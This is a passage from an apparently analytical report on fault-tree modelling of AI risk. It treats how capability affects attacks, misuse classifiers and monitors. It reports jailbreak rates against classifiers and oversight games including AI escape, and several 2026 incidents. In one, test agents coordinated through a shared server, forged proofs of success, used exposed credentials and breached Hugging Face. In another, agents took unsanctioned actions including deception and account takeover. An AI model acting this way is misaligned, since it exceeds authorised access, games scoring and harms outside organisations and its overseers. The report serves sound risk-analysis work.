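One release can't show that capability caused the decline. Astra also has a looped architecture, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and could let a model reason more without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that this design alarmed several safety experts, mainly because they worried that other companies would take it further, not because it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor.

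In a fault tree, Astra's two changes need separate events with separate slopes. Suppose the chance that planted instructions take over an agent falls from 0.5 to 0.1 between a weak model and a strong one, while the chance that the monitor misses the takeover rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The joint probability is 0.05 with either model, but multiplying the two average probabilities gives 0.09. These figures are invented to illustrate the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller described.

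Falling monitorability also affects estimates of a model's propensity to misbehave. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI treats this as evidence of better alignment, and it may well be. But if the flags came from a monitor that relies on the chain of thought, some of the fall could be due to missed cases. If both models misbehaved equally often, a monitor that caught 80 per cent of Sol's misbehaviour and 40 per cent of Astra's would also flag Astra half as often.

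### Which model the safeguard runs on

Refusal training is part of the model it protects, so every new model comes with a new version of the safeguard, which may be better or worse than the last. The attacker and the safeguard share a capability level if the attacker uses the protected model, but not if the attacker uses one company's model to attack another's.

Many monitors and misuse classifiers run on smaller or older models, because checking every exchange with the newest model would be expensive. If the guarded model improves and the monitor stays the same, the monitor may become more likely to fail. AISI warns that a more capable system can even be easier to attack if a weaker monitor can't follow what the system is doing.

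A smaller model can still be an effective safeguard. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that Anthropic uses to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| What the classifier checks | Models it runs on | Serious weaknesses | Per million test queries |
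|---|---|---|---|
| Request and answer separately | Claude Haiku 3.5 and a smaller model | 13 | 18.7 |
| The whole exchange | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 8.8 |
| The whole exchange, in two stages | Claude Haiku 4.5 and a model about a third its size | 5 | 8.8 |

The second and third systems both guarded Claude Opus 4, a much larger model. The rate halved when the classifier began to read requests and answers together, but with so few weaknesses, the difference could easily be chance. The rate didn't change when Cunningham and colleagues moved to a newer base model, though the move helped cut computation by a factor of 5.4. They had also changed the questions and the prizes, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that a more capable classifier was harder to beat.

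The final system adds probes, which are simple formulas applied to the guarded model's internal activity while it writes an answer. A probe therefore draws on the newest model's own processing with almost no extra computation, and it detects signals that the separate classifier misses. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Expert testers outside the prize programme had found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but only with substantial effort and automated tools.

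Evading a classifier can also make the model less capable. Without any attack, Claude Opus 4 answered 74 per cent of GPQA questions correctly. Under two methods of evading the older classifiers, it answered 49 and 32 per cent correctly. The smaller drop lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.1. If the same loss applied to the five-step attack, the strong model's chance per step would fall from 0.7 to 0.44, and its chance of completing all five from 0.168 to 0.016. An analyst who used the unimpaired θ for those steps would then overstate the risk by a factor of ten. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability, so the analyst shouldn't treat this loss as permanent.

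Some safeguards don't use a model, such as the stricter isolation and the encryption of saved model files that OpenAI introduced for Astra. Better models don't automatically strengthen them. As capability rises, their failure probability stays the same if the attacker's model can't help to defeat them, as with a locked door, but increases if the model can help to find a flaw, as with network isolation.

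### Oversight across a capability gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how success at oversight depends on the capability of both sides. In its games, one model tried to maintain oversight and another tried to defeat it. Each model got an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. The difference between the overseer's rating and its opponent's determines the overseer's chance of winning, on the same curve as for attackers and defenders in the previous section. A difference of 400 Elo points equals 2.3 logits.

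However, a one-point gain in general ability may not add one point of skill at the game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by Chatbot Arena scores, which are based on people's votes on models' answers, and fitted a separate slope for each role to relate general ability to skill. If both models gain the same amount of general ability, the side with the steeper slope gains more skill.

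| Game | Skill at defeating oversight | Skill at oversight | Oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia: villagers identify a hidden killer | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Debate: a judge picks the correct side | Roughly constant | Rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code: an auditor looks for a hidden flaw | Rises | Rises more slowly | 10.0% |
| Wargames: a monitor stops a fictional AI from escaping | Roughly constant | Rises | 9.4% |

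In three of the games, equal progress on both sides helps the overseer. But the last column shows that oversight usually fails when the gap in general ability is large. Debate is hardly an exception, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

Backdoor Code appears to favour the attacker because more capable models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked. Given a working backdoor, they were no better than less capable models at getting it past the auditor. In a fault tree, the increase in attack success with capability therefore belongs to the step of writing the backdoor, while the auditor's chance of failure stays roughly constant as the attacker's capability rises. An analyst who applied the increase to both events would count it twice.

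The percentages assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, and Engels and colleagues multiply the stages' probabilities of success. They acknowledge that dependence between stages could make the errors larger or smaller. The games are simple, and the models misbehaved only because they were instructed to, so the signs of the slopes are more useful than the percentages.

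### A separate node for the defender

The first example gave the attacker and the safeguard the same θ, so the defender had the strong model whenever the attacker did. In practice, defenders take time to deploy it. This delay matters in software repair. In CWE-bench, more capable agents repaired more of the planted flaws, so the chance that a flaw survives an AI review probably falls with capability. But a repair protects nobody until the software's owner installs it, and attackers can use the same model to look for flaws in the meantime.

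Defenders may also leave capability unused. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight an organisation achieves, because cost or negligence can lead it to skip checks it could have made.

An analyst can represent this by giving the defender its own capability, θ_D, alongside the attacker's, θ_A:

log-odds that the safeguard fails = m_A × θ_A − m_D × θ_D − e,

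where m_A and m_D are the two slopes and e stands for the effort put into the defence. On AISI's evidence, e probably varies more between safeguards than the effect of θ_D does.

To see what a delay does, suppose the attacker switches from the weak model to the strong one midway through the year, and attempts come at a steady rate. When both sides have the same model, the safeguard fails with the same probabilities as before. It fails with probability 0.8 if only the attacker has the strong model and 0.03 if only the defender does.

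| When the defender gets the strong model | Product of the averages | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the attacker | 0.073 | 0.048 |
| At the same time | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Three months after | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Six months after | 0.26 | 0.31 |

A three-month delay triples the year's average risk, and about three-quarters of that risk falls within those three months. Assuming independence overstates the risk when the defender keeps up, gives nearly the right figure when the delay is three months, and understates the risk when the delay is six months.

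AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a capability and malicious actors being able to use it. Developers can lengthen this period by putting strong safeguards on the leading models. They can also delay their own use of a model until their defences are ready. OpenAI kept many Astra workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems, and it is investing in using its models to test those systems against simulated attacks.

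A simulation should link the attackers' capability, θ_A, to the defenders', θ_D, without making them equal. Each run can draw one path for the best available capability over time, then one delay before attackers get access and another before defenders deploy it. Drawing θ_A and θ_D independently would, in many runs, give one side a model years ahead of the other's, while using one θ for both would remove the months when the attacker is ahead.

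## More attempts: adoption, autonomy and the frequency of initiating events

The misuse tree assumed 50 attempted thefts a year for both models. But an attempt succeeds once in 4,000 times with the weak model and once in 38 with the strong one, and attackers would probably notice the difference. If an attempt costs $1,000 and a successful theft earns $50,000, the average attempt loses money with the weak model and makes money with the strong one. The number of attempts therefore also depends on capability, so the analyst should write the frequency of the initiating event as λ(θ).

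The expected number of harms per year is

E[λ(θ) × p(θ)],

where p(θ) is the chance that an attempt succeeds at capability level θ. If λ and p both rise with θ, this is larger than E[λ(θ)] × E[p(θ)], for the same reason as with two attack steps.

Suppose attackers are equally likely to have the weak model or the strong one all year. They make 20 attempts if they have the weak model and 80 if they have the strong one, so the average is still 50.

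| Calculation | Thefts per year |
|---|---|
| Average frequency × the three average step probabilities | 0.30 |
| Average frequency × average probability of the whole attack | 0.66 |
| Frequency × probability for each model, then averaged | 1.05 |

Nearly all the thefts happen with the strong model, so the second row is too low by a factor of about 1.6, the ratio of 80 attempts to 50.

An analyst who has already weighted the models by their share of attempts shouldn't make this correction again. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give a probability of 0.021 per attempt, and 50 attempts at that rate come to the same 1.05 thefts.

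Once a model succeeds at nearly every attempt, further gains in capability can increase the number of harms only by increasing the number of attempts.

### New attackers and busier ones

SaferAI's models split attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, and capability can raise both. In the $1,000 attack, the strong model raises the number of attackers, because people who had no reason to try the attack with the weak model now have one. If a safeguard cut the strong model's chance of success by a third, the attack would lose money again and many attackers might stop trying. A tree with a fixed 50 attempts would include only the one-third reduction, not the drop in attempts.

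Better models can also let each attacker try more often. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an industry analyst quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent signals new phase in cybersecurity risks*, claims that turning a published software fix into a working attack now takes hours, while companies install fixes no faster than they did a decade ago. If companies take 30 days to install a fix, an attacker who needs 20 days to write the attack has 10 days to use it, while one who needs a few hours has nearly all 30.

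New attackers are often less skilled than existing ones, so the average success rate can fall as capability rises. Suppose ten experts attempt an attack with the weak model and each succeeds with probability 0.3. With the strong model their chance rises to 0.5, but 90 novices also try, each with a 0.1 chance of success. The expected number of successes rises from 3 to 14, while the success rate per attempt falls from 0.3 to 0.14. If the two models are equally likely, the true average is 8.5 successes, but the usual calculation, which multiplies average attempts by average success rate, gives 12.1. It overstates the risk here even though the strong model helps every expert. Building a separate tree for each kind of attacker avoids the problem.

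There is little good evidence on how many attacks AI has added. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* cites the company's 2026 survey of data breaches, in which a quarter of malicious breaches were AI-enabled, a 56 per cent increase on the year before. But criminals who would have attacked anyway may have started using AI, which would raise AI's share of breaches without increasing the total. IBM also sells security services, so it has an interest in the result.

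### More agents and longer runs

When the initiating event is an AI agent leaving its authorised scope, the frequency depends on how many agents are running, for how long, and how often each one strays.

The number of agents is growing fast, though public data measure it indirectly. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that GitHub handled about one billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the 2025 rate. People make many of those commits, so the number of agents may have grown faster or slower than the number of commits.

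Anthropic has published a more direct count of its own agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month, roughly one per agent every 80 seconds. If one decision in a billion started a serious incident, 30,000 agents would cause about one a month, while a single agent at that pace would take about 2,500 years to cause one.

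A monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 over the month. A second system reviews the agents' records afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks and sends about 50 of them to a person. An analyst shouldn't use any of these numbers as λ, because they count alarms. Some blocked actions were probably harmless, and the monitors may have missed some harmful actions.

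The longest runs are also getting longer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's study of its coding tool, Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of run length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

This change would hardly matter if incidents were equally likely in every minute, because one 45-minute run in every thousand adds less than three seconds to the average. It matters more if incidents come mainly from long runs, in which an agent has time to try several ways around an obstacle. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says Mythos Preview can work for at least 16 hours, but that figure is a METR time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people and doesn't show how long the model ran.

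### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and launched tens of thousands of agents.

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but the agents all downloaded software packages through one internal server. On 8 July an agent began leaving messages there for others. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the server as a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack.

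Many of the agents looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks because of a mistake in the test. They soon worked out how to forge the proof of success, but their reasoning showed they expected the scoring program to reject it. Records of other ExploitGym runs might reveal how the scoring worked, and Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find them. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next morning it found a way to make the company's server return unrelated data, and within hours hundreds of agents were using the same method. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

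The Hugging Face breach can be counted in several ways. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports one incident involving about 700 agents, from which Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. A fault tree should probably treat it as one initiating event, because most of the agents joined an attack that was already under way. The number of agents should still raise the probabilities of the later steps, since hundreds of agents sharing what they find are more likely to succeed than one.

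Two earlier episodes could count as separate initiating events. By 26 May, agents in training had used a flaw in the same server to reach the internet, and on 26 June other agents gained administrator access to the server. Staff found the activity through a monitoring alert the next day but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. An analyst who counts only publicly known break-ins would leave out both.

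The chance that an agent joined the attack also depends on which agents the analyst counts. About 0.7 to 7 per cent of all the agents launched took part, depending on how many "tens of thousands" means. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part.

The incident is weaker evidence that more capable models start more incidents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an unreleased research model. If Sol powered 5 per cent of the agents, the two models were about equally active per agent. If it powered half of them, each research-model agent was about 19 times as active as each Sol agent. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol and highly persistent,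 so any difference in activity may have come more from propensity than from capability.

### Other incidents in 2026

Test agents at other companies also reached real systems. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported three such cases at Anthropic. The company blamed failures in its test environments, according to *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026). At Meta, a misconfigured test gave a model internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in an outside service. Irregular, which ran the test, said the incident involved neither an escape from the test environment nor a sophisticated attack.

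Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in July and August. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents also broke into one other outside service, so counting victims would give a different total from counting incidents. In September OpenAI published six more reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models.

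None of these counts is a rate. Five cases could be 1 per cent of 500 tests or 0.01 per cent of 50,000. If companies ran ten times as many tests this year as last, incidents could increase tenfold without any model becoming more likely to cause one. The UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised action in 10 of 122 test runs, which is a rate, at least for those test conditions.

The counts also depend on what companies notice and disclose. OpenAI's six reports were the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*), so more frequent reports may partly reflect the new rules. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs.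 If Hugging Face had been less watchful, the incident might not have been counted.

The Anthropic and Meta cases also suggest splitting the initiating event in two, because the model's capability probably affects what an agent does with an internet connection but not how often staff accidentally leave a test connected.

### Many copies of one model

Running many copies of one model makes the number of incidents per year harder to predict. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents on the same model. Depending on the model, each agent has either a 0.0001 or a 0.0009 chance of starting an incident during the year, and the analyst thinks the two are equally likely. The expected number of incidents is then either one or nine. If incidents start independently once the rate is known, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of rare events.

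| Incidents in a year | Fixed rate of 5 | Rate of 1 or 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| 10 or more | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Both columns average five incidents a year. A response team that can handle nine a year would be overwhelmed in about one year in 30 if the rate is fixed, but in one year in five if the rate could be 1 or 9.

The extra spread comes from sharing a model, as it did for the ten attempts at the five-step attack. If each agent's capability varied separately, the results would match the column for a fixed rate of 5. The variance of the yearly count is

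Var(N) = E[λ] + Var(λ),

which is 5 for the fixed rate and 5 + 16 = 21 for the uncertain one. With ten times as many agents, the average rises to 50 and the variance to 50 + 1,600. The standard deviation is then about 41 incidents, compared with 7 for a fixed rate of 50.

After a year without incidents, the analyst can be almost certain that the model had the lower rate. That is only weak evidence about the next year if the company replaces the model.

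### Price, policy and restricted release

A more capable model won't lead to more attempts if few people can use it. Anthropic first gave Mythos only to a handful of American companies, to find and fix flaws in software. In June 2026 the American government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Pande (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Agent Escaped Its Test and Hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI Reveals* that the government later lifted the restrictions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol went through similar controls before its worldwide release. Anthropic also withheld a model that outscored both versions of Mythos on a test of how well a model could replace the company's researchers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi suggests that it may have been too specialised or too dangerous to release.

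Restrictions like these can reverse the link between capability and frequency. Suppose attackers still make 50 attempts a year on the customer records, but only 5 per cent of them involve the strong model. The expected number of thefts falls to 0.08 a year. An analyst who gave the two models equal weight would get 0.66, which is more than eight times as high. The strong model still accounts for about 85 per cent of the remaining thefts, so if even a few more attackers got around the restrictions, thefts would rise considerably.

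Restricted release may only delay the increase. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. If that gap also holds for the skills an attack needs, attackers get an unrestricted model of similar ability a few months later.

Price also limits attempts. Wijk and colleagues spent six days analysing the Hugging Face incident, mostly with GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided free. Few criminals could pay for agents on that scale. If a new model doubles the chance of success but costs ten times as much per attempt, an attacker with a fixed budget will achieve a fifth as many successes with it. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the supply of computing power, which could keep prices high.

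None of this limits a developer's own use of its models. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's 30,000 agents were working inside the company. In a fault tree for misuse by outsiders, the frequency of initiating events should therefore be based on the models outsiders can use, while a tree for agents that leave their authorised scope must also include unreleased models.

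More capable agents might also stray less often. Anthropic reported that its latest model stopped pursuing its target once it recognised that it had reached the real internet. OpenAI expects incidents like the Hugging Face attack to become more common as models with strong hacking skills spread. Incidents could become more common even if each agent strays less often, because the number of agents can grow faster than the rate per agent falls. If each agent strays half as often but there are ten times as many agents, the number of incidents rises fivefold.

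## Dependence that remains when capability is fixed

Even an analyst who knew capability θ exactly couldn't safely multiply together the probabilities p(θ) of the basic events. Suppose two attackers use the same model, one against a neglected network and the other against a well-run one. The first will probably find it easier both to get in and to copy the records out. Basic events are therefore at best roughly independent given capability, and the dependence that remains is called residual dependence.

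The number of events a hidden cause affects largely determines how much dependence remains. Suppose that, at one capability level, each of five steps succeeds half the time on average. A hidden condition can make a step's probability of success 0.3 or 0.7, with equal chance.

| What the steps share at this capability level | All five succeed | Ratio to independence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.031 | 1 |
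| One condition affects two of the steps | 0.036 | 1.2 |
| One condition affects all five | 0.085 | 2.7 |
| One condition helps three steps and hinders the other two | 0.022 | 0.7 |

### Hard and easy targets

Targets differ in difficulty, as do the inputs to a program. Separately written programs tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled programs as random draws from all those that programmers might write to one specification. They proved that such programs fail independently only if the share that fails is the same for practically every input.

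Rare failures can still be strongly dependent. In an example invented by Eckhardt and Lee, about 99 per cent of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. The average failure rate is about 2 in 10,000, yet two programs fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. With independent failures, a majority vote among five programs would be enough to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, but Eckhardt and Lee calculated that it would take 17 programs in their example.

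Adding programs to a majority vote can make it less accurate on inputs that most of the programs get wrong. The same would apply to a panel of AI monitors voting on whether an action is dangerous. If 60 per cent of monitors misjudge a certain kind of action, the majority vote is wrong 65 per cent of the time with a panel of three and 68 per cent with a panel of five.

In the misuse tree, the company under attack is the shared cause, in place of the input. A badly maintained network makes it easier to break in, move around and copy records, so the steps of an attack on one company tend to succeed or fail together. The company's network has little effect on the misuse classifier, because the classifier screens requests to the model.

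Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over randomly chosen programs. Two particular programs may never fail on the same input. A developer with two classifiers therefore has to test that pair.

### More than one ability

A single θ also hides differences between skills. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 1,040 planning questions to eleven open-weight models, using several prompting methods. They then compared statistical models with one to four abilities.

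Two abilities gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. The first is judging whether an action is possible and what it would change. The second is working out which situations can be reached at all, and what every successful plan must pass through. Strength in one didn't make up for weakness in the other, so the chance of a correct answer was a product:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Adding a second ability to the fitted model improved its predictions modestly. On answers left out of the fit, the typical probability it gave to the actual result rose from 0.70 to 0.72. For forecasting, it matters more that the first ability rose with model size and longer reasoning, while the second stayed nearly flat. A model's success at an attack step that needs the second ability could therefore lag well behind its overall score. But the largest models tested had 27 billion parameters, and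 Huang and colleagues didn't test leading commercial models, which may not have the same weakness.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) modelled knowledge and reasoning as separate abilities. It estimated both from questions in eight scientific fields, then used them to predict success in more than 25,000 agent runs. Reasoning accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variance, and the field and breadth of the task for 30.1 per cent. This is weaker evidence that the two abilities are distinct, because the researchers built the split into their questions and tested only three models, all now old. It does suggest that a task's difficulty matters a good deal even after ability is known.

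As with safeguards, attack steps that use different skills may succeed together less often than θ predicts, because a model that is above its overall score on one skill must be below it on another. The last row of the table has this pattern, so multiplying p(θ) there overstates the risk.

### The attacker, and what a run carries forward

When a person carries out the attack with a model's help, their skill affects every step they do themselves. Skilled attackers probably also word their requests better, which makes the misuse classifier more likely to fail. Persistence raises both the number of attempts and the chance of passing any step that the attacker can retry. These dependencies are all positive. Using separate trees for novices and experts removes much of the dependence due to skill.

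Within one run, each step builds on the results of earlier ones. A password found at step two may make step five trivial, while a wrong belief about the network can spoil every later step. Huang and colleagues measured something similar by giving two models lists of reachable situations. A complete and correct list raised accuracy by 13 to 15 percentage points, while a false list lowered it by 22.8 points for one model and 28.5 for the other. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. An early mistake may therefore hurt later steps more than an early success helps them.

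The strength of this link depends on the task. Ríos-García and colleagues inserted steps from earlier runs into an agent's history before it started. For routine workflows, one or two successful steps were enough to improve its results. When the agent had to form and test hypotheses, only a nearly complete record of a successful run helped.

Some dependence between steps in a run is negative. A noisy break-in may succeed but alert the defenders, which makes the next step harder. An agent that uses most of its token limit getting into a network has less left for finding the records.

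### Propensity as a second parent

An analyst can add propensity to the item response formula as a second parent, ψ:

log-odds of event i = aᵢ(θ − bᵢ) + cᵢψ,

where cᵢ is how strongly the event responds to it. If ψ is a tendency to exceed authorised scope, it raises the frequency of the initiating event. It probably also raises the chance that the agent hides what it has done, so the monitor is more likely to fail in just those runs where the agent strays. Multiplying the two probabilities at a given θ would then understate the risk.

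The sign of the dependence varies with the propensity. A strong tendency to follow instructions makes a model less likely to stray but may make it more willing to help an attacker. A tendency to refuse links the steps of a misuse attack, because a model that refuses the first request is more likely to refuse the next. A tendency to cheat also affects the estimate of θ, as the three very different readings of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon showed.

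### Looking for correlated errors

To test for residual dependence, an analyst fits an item response model and records the error for each agent on each task. The error is the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) minus the predicted probability of a pass. If capability explains everything the tasks have in common, the errors on any two tasks should be almost uncorrelated across agents.

Suppose 100 agents of equal ability attempt two tasks, each with a predicted pass rate of 0.5. If the results are independent, about 25 agents should pass both tasks and 25 should fail both. If 35 pass both and 35 fail both, the results have a correlation of 0.4, and the tasks share some factor other than ability (θ).

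AI tests rarely include 100 agents. CWE-bench has eleven, so a correlation between two of its tasks has a standard error of about 0.3. Its 250 tasks also form 31,125 pairs, so well over a thousand would look significant by chance. Averaging the correlations within groups of similar tasks is more reliable than testing each pair separately. An analyst can also check, as Huang and colleagues did, whether adding a second ability improves predictions on results left out of the fit.

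A correlation doesn't identify its cause, but a tester can narrow the possibilities by holding more things constant. For attacks with no human involved, the comparisons are:

| Runs compared | What could still correlate the errors |
|---|---|
| Different models of equal θ, on different targets | Separate abilities, propensity, target hardness, carry-over within a run |
| One model, on different targets | Target hardness, carry-over within a run |
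| One model, on one target, many times | Carry-over within a run |

The last comparison is complicated because normally only runs that pass step one reach step two. The tester can start some runs at step two, with step one already completed for them. If those runs do worse than runs that completed step one unaided, the agent probably gained something useful while completing it.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

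AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a real case in which events clustered. In July, AISI ran a cyber test 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' misuse classifiers off. In August, it disclosed that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, all within ten of the runs.

If the actions had fallen at random, the expected number of runs containing at least one would be

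122 × (1 − (121/122)¹⁹) ≈ 18.

Two explanations are possible. Some models may be more likely to stray, or one action in a run may go with others in the same run. The counts for each model help to separate them:

| Model | Runs | Actions | Runs with an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

If each model's actions are scattered at random over its own runs, about 16 runs contain an action, so differences between models explain only a small part of the gap. In the 43 Mythos runs, 17 actions placed at random would fall in nine or fewer runs only about once in 3,000 trials.

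Much of the bunching may come from a single run. A reader commenting on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) counted seven of the actions in one Mythos 5 run. If that is right, the other ten were spread over eight of the remaining 42 runs, close to the roughly nine expected by chance.

That run lasted about 34.5 hours, according to the timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces from AISI's technical report. The agent searched GitHub and apparently mistook an unrelated project for part of the test. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* explains that a few words in the project's name and a developer's email address matched the test. The agent then tried to add malicious code to the project, invented people to endorse it and sent files to the developers. All of these actions followed from one mistake, and none could have solved the task because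 the target was wrong. They could be counted as seven actions or one campaign, depending on the definition. AISI says the 19 weren't separate incidents.

The set-up could also have caused bunching. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI's post doesn't say how many Mythos runs had this fault. If 15 did, and all 17 actions had been spread at random among them, about ten runs would have had at least one action, close to the nine observed. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also strayed in some runs with correct instructions.

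The runs were also not independent of one another. Chaos Labs reports that one Mythos agent published an access token for its GitHub account, and agents in other runs found it and took over the account. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently in the run that produced both of Sol's unsanctioned actions. Without the token, Sol might have taken no unsanctioned actions in 35 runs. If so, the rate of 1 in 35 partly reflects Mythos's publishing the token, not just Sol's own propensity.

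Observers also disagree about which propensity the incident reveals. Schneier read the published prompt and concluded that the models found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. AISI acknowledges that it hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering (deceiving people to gain access). Every run with the same wording had the same loophole, so a clearer prompt might have lowered the rate across all of them.

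To separate these causes, an analyst would need to know each run's model, prompt and length, the time of each action, and any material the run found from other runs. Comparing runs with the same model and prompt would show whether the bunching persists. AISI could then restart many isolated copies of a run from just before its first unsanctioned action. If most copies take an unsanctioned action, the situation or the model's propensity is probably responsible. If few do, but those few go on to take several more, the first action probably leads to the rest.

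As with the Hugging Face attack, an analyst should not count one campaign as many initiating events, so the run is the safer unit here. Nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21 per cent) strayed, whereas treating each action as a separate initiating event gives 40 per cent. Later actions in the same run belong further down the tree, with probabilities conditional on the first action. Even the 21 per cent applies only to Mythos 5 under these test conditions.

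### Which links to include

In a misuse tree, target hardness and attacker skill should be separate variables because each can affect nearly every attack step. In a tree about agents that exceed their scope, propensity should also be a separate variable because it may affect both the initiating event and the safeguards. None of these studies measures how strong these links are in real attacks, so an analyst has to try a range of values for them.

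Separate abilities are worth including when the steps clearly fall into groups, such as writing persuasive messages and exploiting software. Current data can probably support two or three abilities at most. When one step passes specific information to another, such as a password, it is simpler to make the later step conditional on the earlier one.

An analyst can usually leave out a link between only two steps. In the first table, such a link changed the answer by 16 per cent, far less than the likely error in the step probabilities. The exception is a link between two safeguards that are the only barriers to a serious harm. A rough β estimated at fixed capability can account for a link such as shared training data.

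## Building a tree around capability

Once an analyst has decided which links to include, the tree can be built around capability. Capability stays outside the gates, and the analyst solves the tree once for each capability level, as seismic analysts do for each strength of shaking. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose a capability scale and divide it into levels.
2. Mark each event as rising, flat or falling with capability. Include the number of attempts.
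3. Estimate every event at every level.
4. Solve the tree separately at each level.
5. Multiply each result by the probability of its level, and add them up.
6. Add common-cause groups for links that remain at a fixed level.
7. Change the inputs and see how far the answer moves.

### Setting up the levels

Testers need a way to place a new model on the scale. Murray and colleagues considered more than 20 cyber benchmarks and rejected most of them. They looked for benchmarks that no model had come close to completing, that other researchers trusted, and that resembled real attacks, with fixed scoring and tasks that could be ranked by difficulty. For a tree like this one, it matters most that no model has come close to completing the benchmark, because the scale needs room for stronger models.

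Each capability level needs a concrete definition, such as "can do this task but not that one". Otherwise the expert who estimates an attack step and the tester who measures a safeguard may have different models in mind. A useful bottom level is the baseline that Murray and colleagues use, an AI that can't solve even the easiest benchmark task. The analyst can estimate that level from records of attacks made before AI was common.

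When marking events, the analyst should check that no two of them describe the same success. Murray and colleagues sometimes leave out the tactic of evading defences because the other tactics' chances of success already include it. They also account for some preparation failures by lowering the number of attempts. Double counting distorts the result more when the event's probability rises with capability, because the increase is then multiplied in twice.

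*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists usage data, incident reports, capability evaluations and uplift studies as evidence that a risk model should combine. In this tree, usage data are most useful for estimating the number of attempts, capability evaluations for the probability of each capability level, and uplift studies for the attack steps. Incident reports are a check on the final estimate.

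### A worked example

Suppose an attack needs three steps and has to get past two safeguards. One is a misuse classifier that stays the same as models improve. The other is a monitor that runs on the newest model and improves with it. The analyst thinks one of three capability levels will apply all year but doesn't know which. All the figures are invented.

| | Low | Middle | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
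| Probability of the level | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | |
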